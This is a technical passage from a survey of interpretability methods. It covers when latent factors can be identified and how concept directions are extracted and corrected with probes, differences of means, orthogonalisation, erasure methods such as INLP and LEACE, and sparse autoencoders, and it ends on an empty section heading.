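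The discussion so far assumes a known dictionary, but Squires and Ravikumar also derive a classical result for unknown ones. If every combination of up to *s* factors occurs, with freely varying values, only one dictionary with a spark above 2*s* can explain the activations, up to order and scale. They suggest checking the spark of an SAE's dictionary after training. Calculating it exactly is impractical for a large dictionary, and the standard shortcut, which uses the largest overlap between any two directions, can't show that the spark is high enough for SAEs of ordinary size. With 40 active features, the shortcut requires every pair of directions to have a dot product smaller than 1/79, or about 0.013, in absolute value. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with a dot product of at least 0.032.

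Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a condition that is easier to measure. For any two combinations of features that occur on real inputs, the directions of all the features in both must be nearly at right angles to one another. If the SAE also reconstructs activations accurately and its features occur in varied enough combinations, separate training runs must produce nearly the same dictionary and the same active features. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the inputs equally well while activating different features, so a stable dictionary does not by itself guarantee stable active features.

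Users rarely know how many factors a model has, so their dictionary may be the wrong size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume a true dictionary with at most *K* features active per input. If the features occur in rich enough combinations, no other dictionary that satisfies the same conditions can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer total features would need at least 2*K* active features for some inputs.

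For example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until a tree appears alone, and then the person has to say something like "sidewalktree, no sidewalk". But if the tree and sidewalk always appeared together, no method could separate them.

The theory also predicts that a small SAE will find the most common features and that larger SAEs will find them too. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. This is good evidence that some of the structure SAEs find is in the activations, even though the rest often differs between SAEs trained from different random seeds.

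### Pairs, interventions and filtered datasets

We can use pairs of related inputs to choose between the two sets of factors, even when the factors are Gaussian and the mixing is nonlinear. Take two images that have the same *c* but different *u*. They differ in one factor when described by *c* and *u*, but in two when described by *a* and *b*. If we know that only one factor changed, only the first description fits.

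Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that pairs of images are enough to separate the factors if we know how many factors changed between the two images, even if we don't know which. With unlimited pairs, any model that matches the data and the assumptions recovers each factor up to order and an invertible rescaling. The factors must be independent and continuous, and the image must determine them. The pairs must also be varied enough that, for every factor, there can be two pairs in which it is the only factor unchanged in both. This fails if two factors always change together, as shape and colour might in a video where the only change is one object replacing another.

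Nearby video frames of a robot arm are a natural source of pairs, because some joints move while others stay still. In the practical version of the method, the model encodes both images and estimates which coordinates they share. It sets a cutoff halfway between the largest and smallest differences, then gives both images the same value for each coordinate whose difference is below the cutoff. In experiments with over 15,000 models on five datasets, pairs were enough both to learn separate factors reliably and to choose good models without labels. But the method depends on some factors staying fixed. If they all change, at least one coordinate will normally still fall below the cutoff, and the model will learn to ignore a real difference.

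People sometimes know more about a pair of images, such as which factor they share or which one shows the larger object. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows when this information guarantees that the factors can be separated.

Interventions, which change a chosen factor from outside, can identify factors that influence one another. But standard results require at least one intervention on every factor. Natural images or text may require thousands of interventions, and some factors, such as psychological traits, cannot be intervened on at all.

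Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, reduce the data requirements by recovering only the concepts the user chooses. They assume that each concept is a direction in a hidden space, and that an unknown, possibly very complicated function maps this space to the data. The user needs an ordinary dataset and several filtered versions of it, such as one that keeps mostly dark red objects. Recovering *n* concepts typically takes *n* + 2 datasets, including the unfiltered one. For five concepts in data generated by 1,000 factors, that means seven datasets, while causal methods would need at least 1,000 interventions.

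The method works because filtering cancels out everything except the chosen concept. Let *r* be the redness of an object, and suppose a person tries to keep objects with redness *v* but judges redness with Gaussian error of variance σ². If *p* is the density of the original data and *p*′ that of the filtered data, then

log *p*′ − log *p* = −(*r* − *v*)²/(2σ²) + constant.

If red objects also tend to be large, the filtered dataset will contain more large objects, but the right-hand side still depends only on redness. A classifier trained to distinguish filtered from unfiltered data estimates the left-hand side, so it has to learn redness.

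The method recovers the value of each chosen concept, up to a shift and a change of scale, but does not separate the remaining factors. The filters must cover the concepts in varied combinations and at varied levels. For every two concepts, at least one dataset must also filter on the first without the second, or the method cannot distinguish them.

In tests on synthetic data with two to four concepts in three to eight hidden dimensions, the recovered concept values explained 94 to 99 percent of the variance in the true values. Filtering real data is riskier because people may not judge a concept by itself. If people who are asked to keep red objects keep mostly apples, the classifier will also learn something about apples.

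### Concept labels

A concept with labels can be separated from the other factors, because a linear probe can learn its direction from the labels. This takes about as many examples as the layer has dimensions if the labels are exact and the encoding is linear, and more if the labels are noisy. Labels for one concept do not separate the other factors from one another.

When *u* closely follows *c*, ordinary examples barely help distinguish the right direction from one that mixes the two. The most useful examples to label are therefore those in which the concept appears without the factors that usually accompany it.

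The assumptions fail in different ways, and some failures are easier to notice than others.

| Assumption | What it guarantees | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, at most one Gaussian, mixed linearly | All factors, up to order and scale | Recovered factors predict one another, or several look Gaussian |
| Factors that affect separate pixels | All linearly encoded factors, even if correlated | No choice of directions gives separate image regions |
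| Few active factors, in varied combinations | The dictionary, up to order and scale | Different random seeds give different features |
| Pairs that share some factors | All factors, up to order and rescaling | Nearly every coordinate changes in every pair |
| An intervention on every factor | All factors and their causal relations | An intervention changes factors that should not depend on its target |
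| Datasets filtered by concept | The chosen concepts, up to shift and scale | Filters for different levels of a concept give different directions |
| Concept labels | The labelled concepts only | Readings fail when a usual companion is absent |

### Unique factors that people may not understand

People may not understand a factor even if it can be recovered uniquely. If scenes are lit by red, green and blue lamps whose brightness varies independently, ICA might recover the brightness of each lamp perfectly. But a person would describe the light by its hue and overall brightness, and might not realise that yellow light contains any green. Rajendran and colleagues argue more generally that people can invent any number of concepts, and that there is no reason to expect these to match the factors that produced the data.

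Consistency between training runs does not close this gap either. Nelson and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE on activations from a small language model. The kind whose runs agreed most about which features were active recovered concepts people had specified in advance no better than the others, and all four scored about 91 percent. Nelson and colleagues treat consistency as a minimum requirement, since two runs that disagree cannot both have found the true factors.

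Of these sources of information, only labels and filters start from concepts people already have. With the others, someone still has to work out what each recovered factor means and whether it meets the conditions for alignment.

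## Extracting a concept from labelled examples

When people have labels for a concept, they can look for its direction in a trained model in four steps:

1. Choose examples with and without the concept, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Fit a direction to those activations.
3. Check what else the direction carries.
4. Correct the direction, or go back and choose better examples.

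Steps 3 and 4 are the hard ones, because a direction can classify nearly every example correctly and still encode a good deal of another factor. The choice of layer also matters, since image models tend to represent colours and edges in early layers and more abstract concepts near the output. It also helps to split the examples. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) uses one set to estimate a direction, another to train the probes that check it, and a third for the final scores.

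### Probes, differences of means and concept activation vectors

Let *h* be the activation vector for an example and *t* its label, +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. A linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations, *w* · *h* + *b*. One common way to choose the weights is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

minimise Σ (*t* − *w* · *h* − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖².

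Logistic regression and support vector machines penalise errors differently, but both produce a weight vector *w*, whose direction is the estimate of the concept.

The difference of class means needs no optimisation:

*d* = mean(*h* | *t* = +1) − mean(*h* | *t* = −1).

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a vector meant to point from the activations of examples without the concept to those of examples with it. Been Kim and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2018, used the weight vector of a linear classifier, but a difference of means also qualifies. CAVs help to test whether a concept matters to a model's answer. If *f*(*h*) is the model's score for some class, its sensitivity to a concept with vector *v* is

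∇*f*(*h*) · *v*,

the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along *v*. The TCAV score is the share of examples containing the concept for which this number is positive. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has little influence, provided that *v* really is the concept's direction.

### A worked example

Suppose a concept *c* and another factor *u* are each +1 or −1 equally often and agree in 80 percent of examples (a correlation of 0.6). The layer stores them on separate axes, *h* = (*c*, *u*), so the right direction for *c* is (1, 0).

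In the examples, *u* averages 0.6 when *c* is 1 and −0.6 when *c* is −1. The class means are therefore (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6), and their difference, (2, 1.2), is about 31 degrees off the true axis. The layer separates the two factors perfectly, so the tilt comes entirely from the correlation between *c* and *u* in the examples.

A least-squares probe without a penalty has the weights

*w* = Σ⁻¹*k*,

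where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and *k* is their covariance with *c*. Here *k* is (1, 0.6), which has the same tilt as the difference of means. But Σ records that the two axes are correlated, and multiplying by its inverse gives exactly (1, 0).

Adding independent noise with variance 0.5 to each axis raises the variances in Σ from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the covariances unchanged. This makes *w* proportional to (1.14, 0.30), about 15 degrees from the first axis. The first axis is now a less reliable measure of *c*, and the second supplies extra evidence because *u* usually agrees with *c*, so the tilt isn't a failure of the probe.

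If the noise is Gaussian and the sign of each reading decides the prediction, the three directions compare as follows.

| Direction | Angle from true axis | Accuracy, all examples | Accuracy where *c* and *u* disagree | Change in *u* when steering raises *c* by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True axis, (1, 0) | 0° | 92.1% | 92.1% | 0 |
| Probe, (1.14, 0.30) | 15° | 93.5% | 84.3% | 0.5 |
| Difference of means, (2, 1.2) | 31° | 91.6% | 68.6% | 1.2 |

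The probe predicts *c* better than the true axis does, so the best direction for prediction can differ from the direction the model uses for the concept. The difference of means is only half a percentage point less accurate than the true axis on all examples, but more than 23 points less accurate on those where the factors disagree, so overall accuracy barely reveals the error. Steering with the difference of means moves *u* more than halfway from −1 to 1.

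The same tilt can mislead a test of what the model uses. *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that because probes and CAVs analyse one concept at a time, they can flag a concept the model never used if it correlates with one the model did use. Suppose the model's answer here depends only on *u*, so that its gradient is (0, 1). The sensitivity along (1, 0) is zero, but along (2, 1.2) it is 1.2 for every example, so *c* gets the highest possible TCAV score although the model ignores it.

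When Mueller and colleagues compared probes with SAEs, the probes began to deteriorate before the correlation reached 0.6, which is not an extreme value.

### Pattern-based vectors

Noise can turn a probe away from a concept's direction even when no other factor correlates with the concept. Suppose the layer stores *h* = (*c* + *e*, *e*), where *e* is independent of *c*. The probe (1, −1) subtracts *e* and recovers *c* exactly. But changing *c* moves the activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the probe. The difference of means, (2, 0), does point in the right direction. The vector that reads a concept from the activations generally differs from the vector that writes it into them.

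Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the classifier's weights a filter and recommend a pattern instead. A filter predicts the label from the activations, while a pattern predicts the activations from the label:

*v* = Cov(*h*, *t*)/Var(*t*).

For a yes-or-no concept this has the same direction as the difference of means.

To find the true direction, one study compared activations within pairs of images made to differ only in the concept, such as photographs of skin lesions with and without a timestamp. Patterns were closer than filters to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of one image model, and on all three datasets with such pairs. Filters were better at separating examples with the concept from examples without it.

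Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to train models not to rely on the timestamp, by penalising sensitivity along each vector. They measured relevance, which is how much each pixel contributes to the model's answer. In one architecture, using the pattern reduced the timestamp's share of relevance from 0.62 to 0.26, while none of the four kinds of filter got it below 0.54. The benefit was much smaller in the other two architectures, where the pattern reduced the share from 0.30 to 0.28 and from 0.55 to 0.52. They still suggest filters for tasks that only need to detect whether a concept is present.

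A pattern is unaffected by noise that is independent of the concept, but a factor correlated with the concept can still distort it. In the worked example, the pattern is the difference of means, which is the worst of the three directions.

### Balanced examples and counterfactual pairs

The most direct correction is to remove the correlation between *c* and *u* from the examples. In the worked example, about 400 of 1,000 examples fall into each of the two combinations where *c* and *u* agree, and about 100 into each of the two where they disagree. Keeping 100 from each combination gives a balanced set of 400, on which the difference of means is (2, 0). Balancing discards more examples as the correlation rises, and at a correlation of 0.95 only about 50 of the 1,000 would be left.

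We can get the same direction without discarding any examples. We compute the difference of means separately among examples with *u* = 1 and among those with *u* = −1, then average the two differences. Since *u* is constant within each group, it cancels in each difference.

With many labelled factors, few groups have enough examples, and regression is more practical. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, predict the activations from all the labels at once:

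*B* = (*Y*ᵀ*Y*/*n* + α*I*)⁻¹ *Y*ᵀ*H*/*n*.

Each row of *Y* holds one example's labels and each row of *H* its activations, both with their means subtracted. Each row of *B* is the direction for one concept with the other labelled concepts held fixed. The small constant α stabilizes the estimate when concepts are rare or strongly correlated. In the worked example, with α = 0, the row for *c* is (1, 0). Noise in the activations doesn't bias this direction, because the noise is in the quantity being predicted and averages out.

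Zhou and Gerych tried this with 256 visual concepts and an image-and-text model. Replacing differences of means with joint regression reduced the typical overlap between directions (the root mean square of their cosines) from 0.171 to 0.111. Training small adapter networks on top of the model to push the directions further apart reduced it to 0.057. As in the worked example, the purer directions were worse detectors. AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, was 0.907 for differences of means and 0.868 for the full method.

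Neither balancing nor regression can control for a factor without labels for it, and non-interpretable factors usually have none. Counterfactual pairs can help. If two inputs differ only in the concept, subtracting their activations cancels every other factor, including factors nobody has named. Such pairs are easy to make for some concepts, such as the presence of a timestamp on a photograph, but nobody knows how to rewrite a tweet so that only its author's gender changes. Pairs that cover only some aspects of a concept will also give a direction for only those aspects.

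### Making directions orthogonal

Another approach is to correct the directions themselves. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together in it, on men, and CAVs fitted separately for the two point in similar directions. The researchers instead fitted all the vectors together and penalised overlap:

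*L* = *L*(CAV) + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖².

The rows of *C* are the concept vectors, scaled to length one, so *CC*ᵀ contains the cosine of every pair. The penalty is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other, and it can be weighted to count chosen pairs more heavily. The first term keeps each vector close to its pattern.

They tested the method on two image classifiers, using CelebA and FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds in which each type of beak came with one particular tail 70 percent of the time. Within 300 rounds of optimisation the vectors were at or near right angles to each other, and average AUROC was only slightly lower. In a separate test on CelebA, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 worked best and could improve AUROC a little, while much larger values sharply reduced it. The effect varied by concept, and in one of the classifiers the vector for "pale skin" gained the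 most and the vector for "young" lost the most.

To test steering, they added each necktie vector to an image generator's internal code. The original vector also produced moustaches and eyeglasses, while the orthogonal one added a tie and little else. In a second test, they stamped a time on 40 percent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others, so a classifier for blond hair learned to rely on the stamp. They also put a white box on half of the stamped images and a tenth of the rest. Subtracting the original timestamp vector slightly improved accuracy on stamped images but sharply reduced it on clean ones. Subtracting the orthogonal vector gave good accuracy on both.

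The timestamp test is the best evidence for the method, although it covers only one classifier and one artificial shortcut. The necktie result is based on a few pictures. The AUROC scores are weak evidence that the directions are right, because a badly tilted direction can score well on data with the usual correlations.

This correction succeeds in the worked example only because the layer stores *c* and *u* at right angles. The difference of means for *c* is (2, 1.2) and the one for *u* is (1.2, 2), which are 28 degrees apart. Turning both outwards by the same angle until they are at right angles gives the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the layer stored *c* and *u* 45 degrees apart, each difference of means would start about 17 degrees off, and orthogonalising would leave it 22.5 degrees off in the opposite direction.

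Whether a model should store two concepts at right angles depends on what they mean. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) argues that "car" and "red" should be orthogonal because they are independent, but that "car" and "car door" are related, since an image patch that shows a car door also shows a car. Two later papers give theoretical support for orthogonality among unrelated concepts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that language models will represent such concepts almost at right angles, though it notes that the conditions for this prediction can fail in practice. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives orthogonality as a requirement for models that must recognise concepts in new combinations.

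Making the vectors for related concepts orthogonal can lose information. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) examined vectors for 32 mathematical structures in two language models, using a method that first rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction. If the vectors have equal lengths, the results imply a cosine of about 0.1 between a concept and its parent concept, compared with about 0.02 between unrelated concepts. The vectors contained almost no sign that one concept was a kind of the other, and orthogonalising every pair would remove even this small difference in cosine.

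Orthogonalising directions that are still contaminated can also make retrieval worse. Zhou and Gerych added up the directions for ten attributes of an image and checked whether the image was among the five best matches out of 278. This succeeded 57.5 percent of the time with directions from joint regression, 51.8 percent after they trained the adapters to make the differences of means orthogonal, and 72.8 percent after they trained them to make the regression directions orthogonal.

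It therefore seems best to control for labelled factors first, and then to penalise overlap only between concepts with unrelated meanings, which the weights in Erogullari and colleagues' penalty make possible. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) suggests a weaker condition for related concepts, requiring only that they be orthogonal on average after projecting out what they share with closely related concepts.

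### Erasing an unwanted factor

Erasure changes the activations instead of the concept's direction. To remove a factor with direction *w*, subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*/‖*w*‖²)*w*.

Projecting out one direction is often not enough, because another probe may find the factor along a different direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe for the unwanted factor, projects out its direction, and repeats on the result until no linear probe can predict the factor better than guessing.

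Using probes to remove an unwanted factor depends on each probe picking up only that factor. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can also use the wanted factor, even when the unwanted one alone would give perfect accuracy. This is because common training methods favour a large margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example, and using both factors can increase it.

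In a two-dimensional example, the first axis represents the unwanted factor and the second represents the wanted one. The unwanted factor is present in (1, 1) and (3, −1) and absent in (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first axis alone classifies all four examples correctly, with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1)/√2 also does, with a margin of √2, so a maximum-margin probe uses it. Projecting out this direction leaves only the difference between the two coordinates. This maps both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to zero, although they had opposite values of the wanted factor. Later projections can't separate these two examples again, and enough projections can remove everything.

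Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested this on real models, starting with classifiers trained only on examples where the unwanted concept had a single value, so that the classifiers did not use it. Proper erasure should not change such a classifier. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words like "never". At every level of correlation they tried, INLP eventually reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60 percent.

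Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, the unwanted concept was sentence length, which the researchers could change directly. They stopped INLP when the classifier's accuracy began to drop. When the length label agreed with the wanted concept's label in 80 percent of examples, as in the worked example, changing the length then moved the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points. INLP had made the classifier depend on length, which it had previously ignored. A fall in accuracy after INLP is therefore poor evidence that a model was using the erased concept, though researchers had used it that way.

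In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) remove a concept without training a probe. They prove that no linear classifier can predict the label better than guessing if and only if every class has the same mean activations, or equivalently, the activations have zero covariance with the label. LEACE equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, projects out the directions that covary with the label, and reverses the rescaling.

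LEACE needs only one pass, and erasing a yes-or-no concept removes a single dimension. To erase parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at identifying professions fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap between the sexes in how often it recognised a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a concept by steering is the special case of LEACE in which activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction.

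LEACE does much less damage than INLP, but it can't avoid damaging *c* when *c* and *u* are correlated. Erasing *u* from the noise-free worked example turns (*c*, *u*) into (*c* − 0.6*u*, 0). The result is uncorrelated with *u*, but it explains only 64 percent of the variance in *c*. It also still contains information about *u*. Among examples with *c* = 1, the first coordinate is 0.4 when *u* is 1 and 1.6 when *u* is −1.

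One way to address this problem is to protect the wanted concept explicitly. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) require that erasure leave the covariance between the activations and the wanted label unchanged. They tried to remove stereotypes about professions from Llama language models while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in a profession's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This multiplier was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after their method. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with their method. Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes. The new method kept more of the factual signal than LEACE, but the signal's strength still changed, and the method sometimes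 fails in middle layers.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice of method makes no difference if someone retrains a linear classifier on the erased activations without a penalty on its weights. In the worked example, both methods leave only *c* − 0.6*u*, on different axes and scales. The paper's condition matters when the rest of the model stays fixed, as in steering.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, change the goal of erasure. They ask that the activations carry no linear information about *u* among examples with the same value of *c*. If *c* and *u* are correlated, this is incompatible with LEACE's goal. Suppose *u* makes no difference to the mean activations once *c* is fixed. The means for *u* = 1 and *u* = −1 then differ by

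[*p*(*c* = 1 | *u* = 1) − *p*(*c* = 1 | *u* = −1)] × (mean for *c* = 1 − mean for *c* = −1).

The first factor is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the worked example. The product can be zero only if the activations lose their linear information about *c*.

The conditional goal is usually better for extracting a concept. The version of LEACE by He and colleagues removes the differences that *u* makes among examples with the same value of *c*. In the worked example, it deletes the second axis and leaves *c* intact. The reading of *c* still correlates with *u*, but only because *c* itself correlates with *u* in the data.

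The method has had mixed results. He and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays, where the wanted concept was a collapsed lung and the unwanted one was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After ordinary LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The conditional version restored most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, but left tubes about as detectable. It also needs examples labelled for both concepts.

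All these guarantees apply only to the data used to fit the eraser. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to a speech model's representations of 40 speakers' voices and found that it left substantial information about the identity of 40 new speakers. Fitting it to 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Removing more dimensions, up to 700, helped more, but the removed part also contained more and more information about the sounds of speech.

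### Signs of a contaminated direction

Several signs suggest that a direction carries more than its concept:

- **Accuracy falls where the concept and its usual companion disagree.** Kumar, Tan and Sharma divide the accuracy on these examples by that of a clean probe, trained where the companion has a single value, and measure how far the ratio is from 1. In the worked example, taking the true axis as the clean probe, the score is 0.08 for the noisy probe and 0.26 for the difference of means.
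- **The reading predicts the companion among examples with the same concept label.** This check works even when the concept and the companion are correlated, because the label is constant within each group.
- **The direction turns when someone refits it on balanced examples.** A filter may also turn with a new random seed or a different penalty, especially when data are scarce, so it is worth measuring that variation first.
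- **Steering brings in companions**, like the moustaches that came with the neckties.
- **Concepts with unrelated meanings have similar directions.** *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of gender and profession in word embeddings, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse".

The direction may also be only one of several that carry the concept. Naowarat and colleagues found that a logistic probe's direction for gender in BERT was as good at predicting gender as the whole representation. After they removed that direction, though, a new probe could still find much of the same information. A different direction, found with LEACE, predicted gender equally well, and removing it left almost none of that information. The angle between one probe's direction and another concept's may therefore depend more on the choice of probe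 than on the model.

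## Extracting concepts without labels

Labelled examples can only be used to find concepts that someone thought to label. To look for other factors, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn features from activations alone. The main reason to use SAEs is to discover these unlabelled factors. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) cites a benchmark on which simple classifiers trained directly on the activations often matched or beat SAE features when labels were available.

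### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector *h* from one layer of a trained model and tries to rebuild it from a few parts.

1. **The encoder** computes a value for every feature and sets most of the values to zero: *f* = σ(*W*ₑ(*h* − *b*) + *a*). Here *W*ₑ is a matrix, *a* and *b* are constant vectors called biases, and σ is a function such as ReLU.
2. **The sparse code** *f* usually has many more entries than *h*, but only a few of them are above zero.
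3. **The decoder** adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value: *ĥ* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*. Each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ*S*(*f*),

where *S* measures how much of the code is in use, for example by adding up its entries. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed budget. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values for each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps *k* per input on average. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold and sets any value below it to zero. In every design the user has to settle, directly or through λ, how many features are active on an average input. This number is called L0.

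Suppose an SAE has three features whose encoder and decoder weights both point along the three factors at 120 degrees in a plane, from the earlier example of superposition, and its biases are zero. Its code then consists of the ReLU readings from that example, which are exact when one factor is active and half the true strength when two are equally active. No choice of weights and biases would let a single ReLU step get every factor and every pair right. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general proof by O'Neill and colleagues (2025) that even when the right dictionary can be found, an encoder of this kind cannot always compute the best sparse code for it.

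The method relies on the earlier assumptions about sparse factors, that only a few are active at once and that they occur in varied combinations. It also assumes that the description with the fewest active features is the one people would find natural. Nothing in the loss refers to human concepts, and Martin-Linares and Ling call sparsity a proxy for interpretability. This proxy fails in several ways, and in each the SAE achieves a lower loss by departing from the concepts people use.

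Training produces numbered features that still need names. The usual way to name a feature is to collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what they have in common. To test the resulting description, researchers ask a language model to use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* for all the features of two SAEs with 32,768 features each, using 100 texts of each kind per feature. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8. Even a high score is weak evidence that training has found a factor the model uses. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well as fully trained ones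 on several standard evaluations.

### One concept split over many features

Suppose the activation for a punctuation mark is *v* + α*r*, where *v* is a direction common to all punctuation and *r* is a direction at right angles to it that differs from mark to mark. Both have length one. An SAE could describe a comma in three ways:

- A general punctuation feature alone needs one active feature and leaves an error of α².
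- A general feature plus one for whatever is special about commas leaves no error but needs two active features.
- A feature with the direction *v* + α*r*, used only for commas, needs one active feature and leaves no error.

The last option gives the lowest training loss whenever the dictionary has room for a feature per mark. The SAE then has features for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. Martin-Linares and Ling, who give this example, point out that the model's behaviour may depend on the general category instead. Enlarging the dictionary often splits features further, into narrower versions of those in a smaller dictionary.

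Splitting is easy to detect with a few labels. Suppose an SAE has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, which make up 50, 40 and 10 percent of punctuation marks. The comma feature alone finds half of the punctuation, and the three features together find all of it. A large gain from combining features that are active on different examples is a sign of splitting. Without labels, one can train a smaller SAE and look for a single feature that covers what several cover in the larger one.

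The same pressure produces compound features. To represent three shapes in three colours, an SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. It can also use nine features, such as "red triangle", with one active at a time, but then "red" is split across three features that each also encode a shape. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for compounds by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. Martin-Linares and Ling report that many features were approximately sparse mixtures drawn from a smaller set. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, cites the example of "Einstein", which breaks up into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". People can interpret both the compounds and their parts, so the choice between them depends on what the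 user wants to know.

### A general concept absorbed by a specific one

Sometimes the general feature exists but does not activate on inputs that a more specific feature covers. Martin-Linares and Ling describe a number feature that stops activating on dates once the SAE has a date feature. If *v* is the direction for numbers and *r* is what dates add to it, a date has the activation *v* + *r*. Separate features for *v* and *r* would both have to be active to reconstruct it. A date feature with the direction *v* + *r* can reconstruct it perfectly alone, so the number feature stays inactive on every date, even though dates contain numbers. Chanin and colleagues named this absorption in 2024, after finding first-letter features that failed to activate on particular words starting with their letter.

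People usually inspect a feature by looking at the examples that activate it most. This cannot reveal absorption, because the examples that the feature misses are not among them. A check for absorption has to start from labelled examples of the general concept. One can then take the examples on which the general feature is inactive and see which other features are active. If the direction of one of these features has a large component along the concept's direction, that feature has probably absorbed the concept. In the example, if *v* and *r* have equal lengths and are at right angles, the cosine between the date feature and *v* is 0.71.

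Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tried to predict when absorption occurs and to measure it in a real model. They apply the word to the opposite outcome, in which the specific concepts disappear into the general one, so that apple, banana and pear share a single direction for fruit. Suppose *k* fruits are active at once, each with the direction *v* + α*r* for its own *r*, and each active feature costs λ. Separate features cost λ*k* and leave no error. A single fruit feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²*k*. The single feature is therefore cheaper when

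λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.33 for four. When only one is active at a time, a single general feature is never the better solution, so punctuation marks, which appear one at a time, split into separate features. SAEs trained on artificial data switched solutions close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept the general feature alongside specific ones.

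Measuring this in a language model was harder. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 families of words from the dictionary WordNet through Pythia-160m, a small model with a public SAE. They had committed in advance to a measure based on single words, the share of a family's members that most strongly activate the same feature. This share should have fallen as the predicted threshold rose, with a correlation of −0.6 or below, but the correlation was +0.41. Family size was part of the problem, because the share expected by chance is a quarter in a family of four but only a tenth in a family of ten. Correcting for this brought the correlation close to zero, and the measure failed again in a model with 410 million parameters.

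They then developed a measure of how much better the SAE's directions match a family's general direction than its members' directions, on average. They fixed the procedure before applying it to new families. Controlling for family size, the measure's correlation with the predicted threshold was −0.61 on 75 new families at layer 6, and −0.91 on 41 at layer 11. Random groupings of words did not reproduce either result. This is good evidence of a pattern across families in one small model, but the pattern was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3, and layers 6 and 11 needed different ways of computing the general direction. The threshold was also approximate, because Zhang and colleagues had to substitute the size of a family for the number of members active at once. Finding out whether a particular feature has a gap still requires labelled examples.

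Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known remedy. They train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest dictionary has no specialised feature for dates, so its general features have to cover them. On Gemma-2-2B, this design substantially reduced splitting, absorption and compound features, but did not eliminate them. A very small dictionary can also cause another kind of error.

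### Correlated factors mixed in one feature

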